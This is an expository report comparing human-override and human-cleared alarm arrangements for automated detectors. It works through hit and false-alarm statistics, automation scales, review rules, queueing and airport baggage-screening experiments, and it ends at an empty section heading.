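# Automated decisions with human override and human-cleared alarms: effects on hits, false alarms and reviewer workload

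## Two ways to divide a decision between a machine and a reviewer

Automatic detectors look for explosives in luggage, tumours in X-rays, speeding cars on motorways and dangerous commands from software agents. They make mistakes, so the organisations that run them usually employ people to check their output. Organisations can arrange this checking in two basic ways. In an automated decision with human override, the machine's action takes effect unless a person stops or reverses it. With a human-cleared alarm, the machine only raises an alarm, and a person must then decide whether to stop or release the item. The choice affects how many real cases get caught, how many harmless ones get stopped, and how much work reviewers and the people under inspection have to do.

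When a cabin bag passes through a scanner at an airport checkpoint, software may mark a patch of the X-ray image as a possible explosive. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) classes such software as diagnostic automation, a low-level kind that supports officers with alerts.

Suppose first that the airport has chosen automated decisions with override. The belt diverts the bag to a secondary search, typically a test for traces of explosive and a search by hand (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019, *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*). An officer can look at the image and call the bag back. If the officer is busy in another lane, the search goes ahead.

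If the airport uses human-cleared alarms instead, the bag stops and its image appears on the officer's screen in artificial colours. Darker, more saturated regions are denser, and the colour sorts materials into three rough groups by atomic number. Most explosives fall in the lowest group, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) explains, but so do many ordinary things such as food. The officer has a few seconds to either uphold the alarm as real and send the bag to be searched, or dismiss it as false and let the passenger have the bag. The usual argument for this arrangement is that people filter out the machine's errors, and *Meta-Transfer Learning Driven Tensor-Shot Detector* (2020) relays a recommendation to use manual supervision in this way, as a second level of inspection.

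If the officer reviewed every flagged bag with the same care and in the same time under both arrangements, and acted on the same judgment, the same bags would be searched. The arrangements differ when the officer is absent, tired, rushed or unsure, because the outcome then depends on the default, which is what happens to an item if the reviewer does nothing. With override, the bag is searched by default, whereas with a human-cleared alarm it waits and holds up the queue behind it, which puts the officer under pressure to answer quickly. In other settings, the item cannot wait. If nobody answers an alarm about a patient's heart rhythm, the effect on the patient is much the same as if somebody had dismissed it.

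Most bags raise no alarm. The airport can have an officer inspect their images too, or let the machine release them without human review, which is known as automatic clearance. An airport can combine automatic clearance with either treatment of flagged bags. Under automatic clearance, no reviewer at the checkpoint can catch a bomb the machine misses, because reviewers see only the bags that raised an alarm.

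### Counting hits and false alarms

The terms used to compare these arrangements come from signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no judgments made on uncertain evidence. A hit is a real case that the detector flags, a miss is a real case that it passes, and a false alarm is a harmless item that it flags. The hit rate H is the share of real cases flagged, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless items flagged. The base rate p, also called prevalence, is the share of all incoming items that are real cases, and it does not depend on the detector.

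Say that 100,000 bags pass through the scanner and 100 of them hold a prohibited item, a base rate of one in a thousand. Say also that the scanner has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. (These are invented figures, and for explosives the base rate is surely far too high.)

| | Scanner raises an alarm | Scanner stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 bags with a prohibited item | 90 hits | 10 misses |
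| 99,900 harmless bags | 4,995 false alarms | 94,905 correct rejections |

The scanner raises 5,085 alarms, of which 90 are real. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are real, is therefore 1.8%, or about one alarm in 57. In general

PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

When p is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, because harmless bags outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1 and even a small percentage of them is a large number. The result surprises people who hear "90% hit rate" and expect most alarms to be real. For half the alarms to be real at that hit rate, the scanner could raise only 90 false alarms in 99,900 harmless bags, which is under one in a thousand.

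In the same table, an officer who clears alarms looks at 5,085 images to find 90 real cases, while an officer who inspects the bags that raised no alarm looks at 94,915 to find 10. Clearing those bags automatically avoids the larger workload but misses those 10 cases.

PPV also does not carry over from a test to a checkpoint. Sterchi and colleagues gave professional screeners a simulated task in which 64 of 128 images contained a prohibited item. At that base rate, the same invented scanner would have a PPV of 95%.

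An operator who finds 4,995 false alarms too many can raise the threshold, the amount of evidence at which a detector gives an alarm. The theory treats the evidence as a single number that is higher on average for dangerous bags than for harmless ones, though the two ranges overlap. The overlap is hard to remove for explosives because improvised devices vary widely and, when built into phones or laptops, can closely resemble the harmless product (*A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection*, 2026). Wherever the operator sets the threshold, some harmless bags lie above it and some dangerous ones below. Raising it therefore reduces hits as well as false alarms, and lowering it increases both.

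A separate quantity measures how far apart the two ranges are. If both follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. (In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the hit rate, not d′.) The example scanner has d′ = 1.28 − (−1.64) = 2.93, allowing for rounding. If d′ stays the same and the threshold is raised until the false-alarm rate drops to 1%, the hit rate drops to 73%. The scanner then raises about 1,070 alarms, one in fifteen of them real, and misses 27 dangerous bags instead of 10. Only a better detector, one with a higher d′, could cut the false alarms this much without missing those 17 extra bags.

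There is a catch in using d′ for people who read baggage images. Prohibited items differ in how hard they are to spot, and this probably spreads the dangerous range more widely than the harmless one. The curves then have unequal widths, and d′ shifts when an officer merely becomes readier to say "yes". Sterchi and colleagues recommend that researchers who lack a full curve of hit rates against false-alarm rates always report a second measure beside it:

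d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

The slope s is the width of the harmless curve divided by that of the dangerous one, with a suggested value of 0.5. If an officer starts with the scanner's rates, flagging 90% of dangerous bags and 5% of harmless ones, and then becomes more cautious and flags 20% of harmless bags, a slope of 0.5 means the hit rate rises to 95%. The officer's d′ falls from 2.93 to 2.52, even though the officer is no worse at the job, while d_a stays at 2.66. A change of arrangement may well change how readily officers flag bags, so a difference in d′ alone is weak evidence that one arrangement makes them better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones.

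These measures describe one detector at a time. A checkpoint has two detectors, the scanner and the officer, and the formulas for combining their measures depend on the review rule.

### The older scales of automation

Engineers classified such divisions of labour long before airports had automatic explosives detection. The best-known scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The version in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) has ten levels, which the right-hand column below applies to the checkpoint.

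| Level | What the computer does | At the checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | Officer reads a plain X-ray image |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or one | Scanner raises an alarm; officer decides and moves the bag |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Belt diverts the bag once the officer upholds the alarm |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Belt diverts the bag unless the officer cancels in time |
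| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | Belt diverts the bag at once and notifies the officer |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs a person only on request or at its own discretion | Automatic clearance, with records that staff may consult or the system may send |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to people | Automatic clearance with no record for anyone to check |

For the choice between alarm and override, the important boundary is between levels 5 and 6. If the person does nothing, the machine's action goes ahead at level 6 and above, but not at level 5 or below. The two levels may be hard to tell apart on a quiet day with an attentive officer.

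However, each level on the scale specifies who has authority over an action, but not which action it is. A belt that searches every flagged bag unless an officer objects is at level 6, and so is a belt that releases every flagged bag unless an officer objects, although the first errs toward needless searches and the second toward missed bombs. The same scanner can also operate at level 5 for the bags it flags and level 10 for the bags it passes.

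In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different level. The scanner with a human-cleared alarm automates most of the acquiring and much of the analysing, and leaves the choice of action to the officer. Switching to an automated decision with human override changes only the last two functions, so the software that reads the image can stay the same.

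The National Research Council added that tasks with more uncertainty and risk should stay at lower levels of automation for choosing an action. Its examples come from air traffic control, where automatically handing an aircraft to another controller has predictable results, but a pilot may be unable to comply with an automatic instruction. The rule is sensible but gives little help at the checkpoint, where holding back the machine's action is also risky. More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with an earlier critic that these models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that human-factors research should study the problems of real situations instead of constrained artificial ones.

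In the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) distinguished management by consent from management by exception. Under management by consent, automation works toward goals set by a person but needs that person's agreement before each new phase or critical procedure. The Airbus A320, for example, will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enables it. Under management by exception, the automation does everything the mission requires unless the pilot objects, and flight management systems could already conduct whole flights that way. Human-cleared alarms are a form of management by consent, and human override is a form of management by exception. Billings leaned toward consent because it keeps pilots involved and aware of what the aircraft is about to do, but he warned that the consent had to be informed and that nobody yet knew how to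 keep it from becoming perfunctory.

Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace management by exception to writers on factory management such as Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 wanted managers to receive only condensed reports in which an assistant had already marked the unusual items. Computers later took over the assistant's job. Dekker and Woods also distinguish an anomaly, which is something wrong in the process itself, from an exception, which is a judgment that whoever is handling the process is handling it badly or soon will be. An officer clearing an alarm has to decide whether there is an anomaly in the bag, while an officer supervising an automatic belt has to notice a reason for doubt and then decide whether the machine is dealing with the bag wrongly.

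### Three things called override

"Human override" can mean a veto before the machine acts, an interruption while it is acting, or a reversal afterwards. Designers and regulators often use the term for all three, but the three differ greatly in how much time the reviewer has and in the consequences for the person affected.

With a veto, the belt holds the flagged bag for, say, ten seconds and then diverts it unless the officer cancels. The officer must decide within that time, while passengers wait. A longer delay gives the officer a better chance of deciding in time but makes the queue longer. The delay has no benefit when there is no officer at the screen.

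An interruption comes when the action is already under way, for example when the bag is moving toward the search table or a colleague has begun to unpack it. The reviewer then has to take over a half-finished job, and the person affected has to live with whatever the machine has already done. Dekker and Woods describe this timing problem for air traffic controllers who supervise aircraft that choose their own routes. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify it and takes on extra work, while one who waits for better evidence may have to take over in the middle of a deteriorating situation. In their view, software that flags trouble does not solve the problem, because it only moves the decision into a device whose threshold typically turns out to be too early or too late.

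A reversal undoes the action once it is complete. It is mainly hardest on the person affected, who lives with the machine's decision until somebody corrects it and who often has to start the correction. It can be the most comfortable of the three for the reviewer, who has no deadline and more facts. At the checkpoint, the officer can return the bag and apologise, but cannot give back the lost twenty minutes or undo a missed flight. A reversal therefore works only to the extent that the action can be undone, and Billings describes a design that takes this into account. The MD-11 airliner's systems reconfigure themselves after many faults, but its manufacturer, Douglas, chose not to fully automate any task that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its mission.

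## How the review rule changes hits, false alarms and hours of work

Sometimes the scanner flags a bag and the officer does not, or the reverse, so the checkpoint needs a rule for those bags. Under a both-must-agree rule, a bag goes to the search table only if both flag it. Under an either-suffices rule, a flag from either one is enough.

Human-cleared alarms with automatic clearance follow the both-must-agree rule, because a bag is searched only if the machine raises an alarm and an officer upholds it. Automated decisions with override follow the same rule, provided the officer looks at every flagged bag in time. A checkpoint follows the either-suffices rule if it treats the machine's alarms as final and has officers inspect every bag the machine did not flag.

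### The two combination rules

Write Hm and Fm for the machine's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and Hh and Fh for the officer's. Suppose for now that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. If both must agree, the chance of stopping a dangerous bag is the product of the two hit rates:

H = Hm · Hh

If either suffices, a dangerous bag gets through only when both miss it, so the miss rates multiply instead:

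H = 1 − (1 − Hm)(1 − Hh)

The same formulas give the combined false-alarm rate, with F in place of H.

The invented scanner from the last section has 90% hits and 5% false alarms. Pairing it with an equally good officer who judges independently gives 81% hits and 0.25% false alarms if both must flag a bag, or 99% hits and 9.75% false alarms if either can. Compared with the scanner alone, each rule improves one rate and worsens the other, much as a change of threshold would. The pair also separates dangerous bags from harmless ones better, because the second judgment adds information. d′ rises from 2.93 to about 3.7 when both must flag a bag and about 3.6 when either can.

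Under the both-must-agree rule, the detector's and reviewer's hit rates are multiplied, so a weak reviewer lowers the overall hit rate as much as an equally weak detector. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows this in a simulation of American food-assistance payments, where an AI system flags payment errors and human reviewers correct them. In the standard case, each step succeeds 80% of the time. When either the AI's detection rate or the reviewers' success rate fell to 60%, review of flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number to 25 with the weaker AI and 24 with the weaker reviewers, since people could then find errors that the AI had not flagged.

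Some systems mix the two rules. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays. The radiologist examines every feature that the software marks or that they notice themselves, and alone judges whether it is probably cancer. Suppose the software marks 90% of cancers, the radiologist would notice 80% unaided, and the radiologist correctly judges 90% of the cancers examined. The hit rate is then (1 − 0.1 × 0.2) × 0.9, or 88%, against 72% for the radiologist alone. The software helps only with noticing, so it cannot lift the hit rate above 90%. Strigini and colleagues doubted that real radiologists fit this model, because they may not notice and judge in separate steps, and may treat a feature differently when the software has marked it.

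### Errors that both of them make

Independence is a strong assumption, because some bags are hard for everybody. Suppose half of the dangerous bags are easy and half are hard, and the scanner and the officer each miss 1% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones, independently within each group. Each misses 10% overall, so if their misses were also independent across all dangerous bags, both would miss the same bag 1% of the time. Instead, both miss 0.01% of the easy bags and 3.6% of the hard ones, which averages to 1.8%. This can happen even if the officer hasn't seen the scanner's verdict.

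Strigini and colleagues handle the problem with a covariance term, c, which is the amount by which the joint rate differs from the product. The two rules become

both must agree: H = Hm · Hh + c

either suffices: H = 1 − (1 − Hm)(1 − Hh) − c

When c is positive, the two parties tend to catch the same bags and miss the same bags. This raises the hit rate if both must agree and lowers it if either suffices. False alarms have their own covariance. If it is positive, human-cleared alarms work less well, because the reviewer, whose job is to remove the machine's false alarms, upholds more of them than the reviewer's own false-alarm rate would suggest. Covariance can also be negative. Strigini and colleagues point out that a tool that excelled at the cancers people find hardest could be very useful even if it did much worse on most others.

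In breast screening, the covariance between radiologists' errors and AI's errors is probably positive. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence that lesions which are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. It proposes that hospitals run a paired-error audit, comparing the clinician's and the model's errors on the same cases against a reference standard. Separate accuracy figures cannot replace this audit because, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* explains, a machine with a higher hit rate than a physician may still miss cases that the physician catches.

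A reviewer who sees the machine's verdict first may also copy its mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions where an AI model had low confidence. The model got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing its two leading answers made people much more accurate on the questions it got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on those it got wrong.

The formula should use h, the chance that the reviewer upholds a true alarm, and f, the chance that the reviewer upholds a false one. The reviewer's hit rate on unmarked images is unsuitable because an alarm always reveals the machine's verdict. With h and f, H = Hm · h and F = Fm · f hold exactly, whether or not the errors are independent. However, somebody has to measure h and f on real alarms under working conditions, and both change as reviewers learn how often the machine is wrong.

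### A worked example from airport security

The counts for a worked example come from Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*. They collected 33,819 X-ray images from checkpoints at a hub airport, and the decisions more than 100 inspectors had made at work. They ran a detection model on the same images and had a screening expert check both sets of decisions.

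| Who stopped the bag | Bags with a prohibited item | Harmless bags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and inspector | 7,448 | 479 |
| Model only | 840 | 4,473 |
| Inspector only | 339 | 745 |
| Neither | none recorded | 19,495 |
| Total | 8,627 | 25,192 |

About a quarter of the bags contained something prohibited, a very high base rate. Most of the prohibited items were everyday things, and power banks alone accounted for 82% of the bags that inspectors stopped. The next table is closer to a search for rare threats. It applies the rates in these data to 10,000 items, 100 of which are real cases, and allows 15 seconds for each image a person reviews.

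| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Harmless items stopped | Images reviewed | Hours of review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 96.1% | 19.7% | 1,946 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspectors alone | 90.3% | 4.9% | 481 | 10,000 | 41.7 |
| Both must agree | 86.3% | 1.9% | 188 | 2,042 | 8.5 |
| Either suffices | see below | 22.6% | 2,239 | 7,958 | 33.2 |

If inspectors clear the model's alarms, they review about 2,040 images, 96 of which show a real case. The review cuts false stops from 1,946 to 188 but misses ten real cases, or one for every 180 false stops avoided. It takes a fifth of the time needed to inspect every image. The hours of work depend on the assumed 15 seconds per image. The checkpoint averaged 21.2 seconds per image, but that is total operating time divided by the number of images, so it includes any time inspectors spent waiting for the next bag. At that pace, the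 review would take 12 hours.

The model and the inspectors tended to stop the same harmless bags. If their errors were independent, both would have stopped 0.96% of these bags, but the actual figure was twice that. Inspectors stopped 9.7% of the harmless bags that the model had flagged and 3.7% of those it had cleared. The most likely explanation is that some harmless objects look like prohibited ones to both people and software.

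The either-suffices rule's hit rate of 100% is meaningless, because the researchers' categories include no bag that the model and the inspector both wrongly cleared. If misses were independent, the other counts would imply about 38 such bags. If the model and the inspector shared misses at twice the independent rate, as they shared false alarms, there would be about 90, and the hit rate would be roughly 99%. That is still high, but it is a poor guide to how often the rule catches weapons, because the model was weaker on the rare categories, which included knives.

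Huang and colleagues also report a hit rate of 96.1% for the arrangement in which inspectors can clear the model's alarms, higher than the inspectors' own 90.3%. This figure wrongly counts as hits 840 bags that the model flagged correctly but the inspectors released. Without those bags, the hit rate is 86.3%. It cannot exceed 90.3%, because both the model and the inspectors must flag a bag for it to count as a hit. Their "false alarm rate" of 37.4% for the model is one minus its PPV, so it cannot be compared with the 19.7% in the table.

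The 10,000-item version is uncertain for two reasons. The inspectors read every image as it came, rather than only images that a machine had already flagged. They also found something prohibited in about one in four bags, and Strigini and colleagues caution that people may perform differently in a trial with many real cases than in practice, where real cases are rare.

### Alarms that nobody examines

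So far we have assumed that the reviewer examines every alarm. Let a be the share of alarms the reviewer examines in time. The result then depends on the default, which is what happens to the rest.

With an automated decision and human override, an unexamined alarm stands. The only true alarms lost are those that the reviewer examines and wrongly dismisses, which is a share a(1 − h). False alarms work the same way, so

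H = Hm[1 − a(1 − h)] and F = Fm[1 − a(1 − f)].

If an unexamined alarm lapses, the item goes free unless the reviewer examines the alarm and upholds it:

H = Hm · a · h and F = Fm · a · f.

At a = 1 both pairs of formulas reduce to Hm · h and Fm · f. In the airport data h is 89.9% and f is 9.7%. If reviewers examine only half of the alarms, the hit rate is 91% and the false-alarm rate 10.8% when the action stands, against 43% and 1.0% when the alarm lapses. For the same 10,000 items:

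| Share of alarms examined | Hours of review | Stopped if the action stands | Stopped if the alarm lapses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 8.5 | 86 real, 188 harmless | 86 real, 188 harmless |
| 50% | 4.3 | 91 real, 1,067 harmless | 43 real, 94 harmless |
| 0% | 0 | 96 real, 1,946 harmless | none |

In the last two columns, more review has opposite effects on hits. When the automated action stands unless a reviewer overrides it, reviewers can only release items, so each extra hour of review loses a few real cases but removes many false stops. When the alarm lapses unless a reviewer confirms it, extra hours raise both hits and false stops.

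The two pairs of formulas differ by Hm(1 − a) for hits and Fm(1 − a) for false alarms, which are the alarms that nobody examined. At a 1% base rate, about 5 in every 100 of these alarms are real cases and the other 95 are harmless items. A designer who picks a default is therefore deciding whether stopping the 5 real cases is worth stopping the 95 harmless items, which depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

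In practice, a varies with the reviewer's other work. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, measured it with 30 students who did flight-like tasks on one screen while a second screen gave engine alarms. Students could check an alarm by calling up the engine readings, or ignore it. Each half-hour session had 18 true alarms and 82 false ones, and the students knew this. They examined 51% of alarms when their other tasks were light and 40% when those tasks were heavy. It is therefore not extreme to assume that half of alarms go unexamined, at least for people who have other tasks.

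The formulas use one value of a for both true and false alarms. This was about right when all the alarms looked and sounded the same, since the students examined 56% of the true ones and 54% of the false ones. One value no longer fit when the system graded its alarms by likelihood, giving 16 "danger" alarms, 14 of them true, and 84 "warning" alarms, only 4 of them true. The students then examined 80% of true alarms and 27% of false ones. That is about 37 checks per session, 14 of them on real faults, compared with 54 checks, 10 of them on real faults, when alarms were ungraded. Where reviewers can tell which alarms are more likely to be true, the formulas need separate values of a for true and false alarms, and a default that lets alarms lapse does less harm.

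### Holding the item until somebody judges it

A third default is to hold each flagged item until a reviewer has reviewed it. Reviewers then decide every alarm, so the hit rate stays at Hm · h and the false-alarm rate at Fm · f. When reviewers fall behind, flagged items wait longer, and most of them are harmless (95% in the 10,000-item example).

The length of the delay depends on how busy the reviewer is. If alarms arrive at random and review times vary widely around an average of s seconds, queueing theory gives the average wait before review starts as

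W = s · u / (1 − u),

where u is the rate at which alarms arrive divided by the rate at which the reviewer can handle them. The denominator shrinks quickly as u approaches 1, so the wait grows much faster than the workload.

Huang and colleagues recorded their images over 11,928 minutes, at a rate of about 170 bags an hour, and the model flagged 39% of them, or 67 an hour. The estimates below assume that this is the flow through one lane and that a remote reviewer needs 15 seconds per image, and so can handle 240 an hour. With one lane, the reviewer is busy 28% of the time and a flagged bag waits 6 seconds on average. With two lanes, the average wait is 19 seconds. With three, the reviewer is busy 83% of the time, the average wait is 75 seconds, and about 43% of flagged bags wait for more than a minute. With four, alarms come in faster than the reviewer can answer them, and the backlog grows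 by 26 bags an hour.

A checkpoint can't let the queue of held bags grow for long. It can add a reviewer, or the reviewer can spend less time on each image, though spending less time probably changes h and f. Otherwise, staff have to release the waiting bags or search them all, which are the other two defaults. A hold works well when the item can wait and there is spare reviewing capacity at the busiest hour. Average capacity is a poor guide because a queue that builds up in the morning rush also delays bags that arrive later.

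### Why the machine's best threshold is wrong for the pair

The calculations so far have taken the machine's threshold as given. Engineers usually choose it based on the machine's own hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that a threshold chosen this way is not the best one for the machine and its operator together.

Sorkin and Woods considered flight decks, power-plant control rooms and automated factories, where an automatic monitor watches a process and alerts a person, who then examines the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. They modelled the machine and the person as two stages, each receiving uncertain evidence. Their errors are partly correlated because some of the uncertainty is common to both. The person's strategy for deciding when to look depends on workload, which depends partly on the machine's threshold. Sorkin and Woods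 found that the whole system's performance was highly sensitive to how threshold and strategy interact, and that a poor setting could confine the system to a narrow range of hit and false-alarm rates.

The hypothetical scanner from the last section shows how this can happen. It screens 100,000 bags, 100 of them dangerous. At the low threshold it gives 5,085 alarms, of which 90 are real, and at the higher threshold it gives 1,072, of which 73 are real. We assume that an officer upholds 90% of true alarms and 10% of false ones, and spends 15 seconds on each image.

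With 21 hours available, the officer can review every alarm at the low threshold. The machine and officer together then catch 81 dangerous bags, compared with only 66 at the high threshold, and stop about 500 harmless ones. Without the officer, the low threshold would be hard to tolerate because the machine would stop nearly 5,000 harmless bags. A reliable second stage is therefore a reason to make the machine more sensitive.

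Suppose instead that the officer has four and a half hours and that unexamined alarms lapse. At the low threshold the officer reaches 21% of the alarms and the pair catches 17 dangerous bags, while at the high threshold the officer reaches all the alarms and the pair catches 66. Raising the threshold makes the machine alone miss 17 more dangerous bags, but the pair misses 49 fewer. If unexamined alarms stand, the low threshold catches 88 dangerous bags with the same four and a half hours, but it also stops about 4,000 harmless ones. Choosing a good threshold therefore requires knowing whether unexamined alarms stand or lapse and how many hours are available for review. The example also assumes that the officer works at a steady rate. Real operators may start ignoring alarms when too many are false, which would make the low threshold even worse.

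*Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* tested the correlation part of the theory. Participants did a tracking task while watching a system for abnormal states with the help of an automatic alarm. The experimenter varied how much of the alarm's information was the same as the participant's. The greater the overlap, the worse the participant and alarm together were at telling normal states from abnormal ones. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the overlap was large, which the experimenter thought was more realistic.

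Lowering an alert's threshold can improve performance even though it adds false alarms. In the experiments reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a tracking task while an imperfect alert warned of conflicts with other aircraft. At a neutral threshold the alert missed 10 of 46 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms, and at a lower one it missed 4 and gave 16. The pilots complied less readily with the alert that gave more false alarms, but accuracy and tracking both improved. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that alerts prone to misses harm performance more than alerts prone to false alarms. Their finding complicates the argument for fewer alarms that could be drawn from Sorkin and Woods, whose result they summarise as showing that a person and a machine may outperform the person alone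 only when the machine's false-alarm rate is relatively low.

The two results disagree less than they seem to. More than half of the aircraft in Wickens and Colcombe's experiment were real conflicts, so 72% of alarms were true even at the lower threshold, compared with 78% at the neutral one, and the pilots had little reason to stop believing the alert. In the airport example, with a 1% base rate, fewer than 5% of alarms are true. The experiment is therefore good evidence against raising the threshold of an alarm that is usually right, but weak evidence about alarms that are nearly always wrong.

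The best threshold may also differ between reviewers. In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021), 47 people corrected texts with a simulated spell-checker that had a sensitive and a less sensitive setting. The spell-checker made the same total number of errors at both settings, but the sensitive one gave more false alarms and fewer misses. On easy texts, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the less sensitive one. On difficult texts, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the better editors did about equally well with either. Several of the statistical tests were not significant, and spell-checking is very different from screening baggage or reading X-rays, so the 30% is only a sign that the effect can be large.

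Letting reviewers choose the setting does not solve the problem. Thirty-five participants preferred one setting, but it was the one they had done better with no more often than chance would predict. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) likewise concluded that users often cannot identify the best setting, partly because the information they need is hard to collect.

A machine's accuracy without human help is also a poor guide to how much review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out long tasks, cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. For both systems to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's, about a third more.

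## Automatic referral and on-screen clearance compared in baggage screening

Baggage screening offers the closest thing to a direct test, because airports use both arrangements for the same kind of alarm. CASRA, a Swiss centre that studies X-ray screening and sells training software for it, explains in *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019) that airports in some countries use on-screen clearance. Screeners, the officers who read the X-ray images, look at the area that an explosives detector has marked and decide whether the bag needs a search. Airports in other countries use automatic referral, which means they search every bag with an explosives alarm, whatever the screener thinks. By 2021, airports in most countries used automatic referral, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25*.

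### From the X-ray image to the search table

The explosives detector draws a red frame on the X-ray image around anything it flags as a possible explosive. The screener must still check the whole image, because the detector does not detect guns or knives. Many airports give the screener 15 seconds to press "OK" or "NOT OK", and European rules require a ten-minute break after at most 20 minutes of this work. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, report hit rates of 75–90% and false alarm rates of 6–20% for detectors that meet the European standard for leaving laptops in bags.

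After the screener clears or rejects a bag, a switch in the belt separates the bags. The German staffing study *Untersuchung der kapazitiven Auswirkungen einer Variation im Personaleinsatz in der Handgepäck-Nachkontrolle* (Hotes and Fischer, 2018) describes a lane designed for Berlin Brandenburg Airport. Cleared trays roll on to the passengers, and rejected trays go to a second belt that holds five. An officer at a search table takes the next tray, calls up its X-ray image and waits for the owner. The officer may wipe the bag with a strip and test the strip for traces of explosive, or open the bag and search it by hand.

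With automatic referral, screeners still inspect the bags without a red frame, so staff search a bag if either the machine or the screener flags it. This is the either-suffices rule from the last section. The screener cannot cancel a referral, so the closest thing to an override is when the officer searching the bag finds nothing and hands it back.

### How many more bombs automatic referral finds

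Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) compared automatic referral, on-screen clearance and screening without a detector in two experiments, reported in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*. The participants were working screeners at two international airports, who differed in experience and familiarity with automation. Automatic referral gave the best detection of the three. It also sent slightly more harmless bags to be searched, but the researchers thought airports could accept the rate. They concluded that airports should consider replacing on-screen clearance with automatic referral.

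How much the detector helped depended on the threat and the screener's experience. A complete bomb, or improvised explosive device, has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and usually wires as well as the explosive charge, and trained screeners learn to spot those parts. A bare explosive is only the charge, which someone could combine with the other parts after the checkpoint, and it often looks like a harmless lump of organic material. Experienced screeners found complete bombs well without the detector, and it improved their detection only of bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year in the job detected both substantially better with it.

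The 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues suggests how large the gap can be for well-hidden bombs. They tested 100 screeners at one airport and analysed the results of 98. All the prohibited articles were inside electrical devices, such as notebook computers, conference phones and kettles. One group saw the devices in separate trays without a detector. Another saw the same trays with a detector's red frames, and a third saw the devices inside packed bags, also with red frames. Each screener judged 384 images, 16 of which showed a bomb. The detector flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 of the 336 images that showed nothing prohibited.

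Screeners upheld 58% of the true alarms when the devices were in trays and 46% when they were in bags. They upheld 13% of the false alarms for trays and 8% for bags. The experiment did not include automatic referral, so the table below estimates its results by counting every alarm as a search and leaving the screeners' answers on unflagged images unchanged.

| | Bombs sent to search | Harmless items sent to search |
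| --- | --- | --- |
| Devices in trays, on-screen clearance | 54% | 9% |
| Devices in trays, automatic referral | 85% | 18% |
| Devices in bags, on-screen clearance | 39% | 4% |
| Devices in bags, automatic referral | 80% | 13% |

The detector alone flagged 75% of the bombs. With packed bags, the screeners who reviewed its alarms on screen sent only about half that share to a search. Automatic referral would have doubled the share of bombs sent to a search, but more than tripled the searches of harmless bags. At a base rate of one bomb in a thousand bags, each extra bomb found would require about 230 extra searches. Real bombs are far rarer, and at one in a million, each would require about 230,000.

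Huegli and colleagues recommended that passengers leave their devices in their bags and that every alarm lead to a search. Leaving devices in bags speeds up the lane because passengers have less to unpack, but it makes bombs harder for screeners to see. Even so, the table shows that automatic referral with devices left in bags would find far more bombs than on-screen clearance with devices in separate trays.

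The gap is much smaller for bombs that are easier to see. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which images of complete bombs were placed in images of ordinary cabin bags. The detector alone caught 75% of the bombs. Screeners who cleared its alarms on screen caught 90–93%, because they also found most of the bombs it missed. Automatic referral could have added at most 10 percentage points. The argument for it therefore depends mainly on bare explosives and on bombs hidden inside other objects.

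### The true alarms that screeners dismiss

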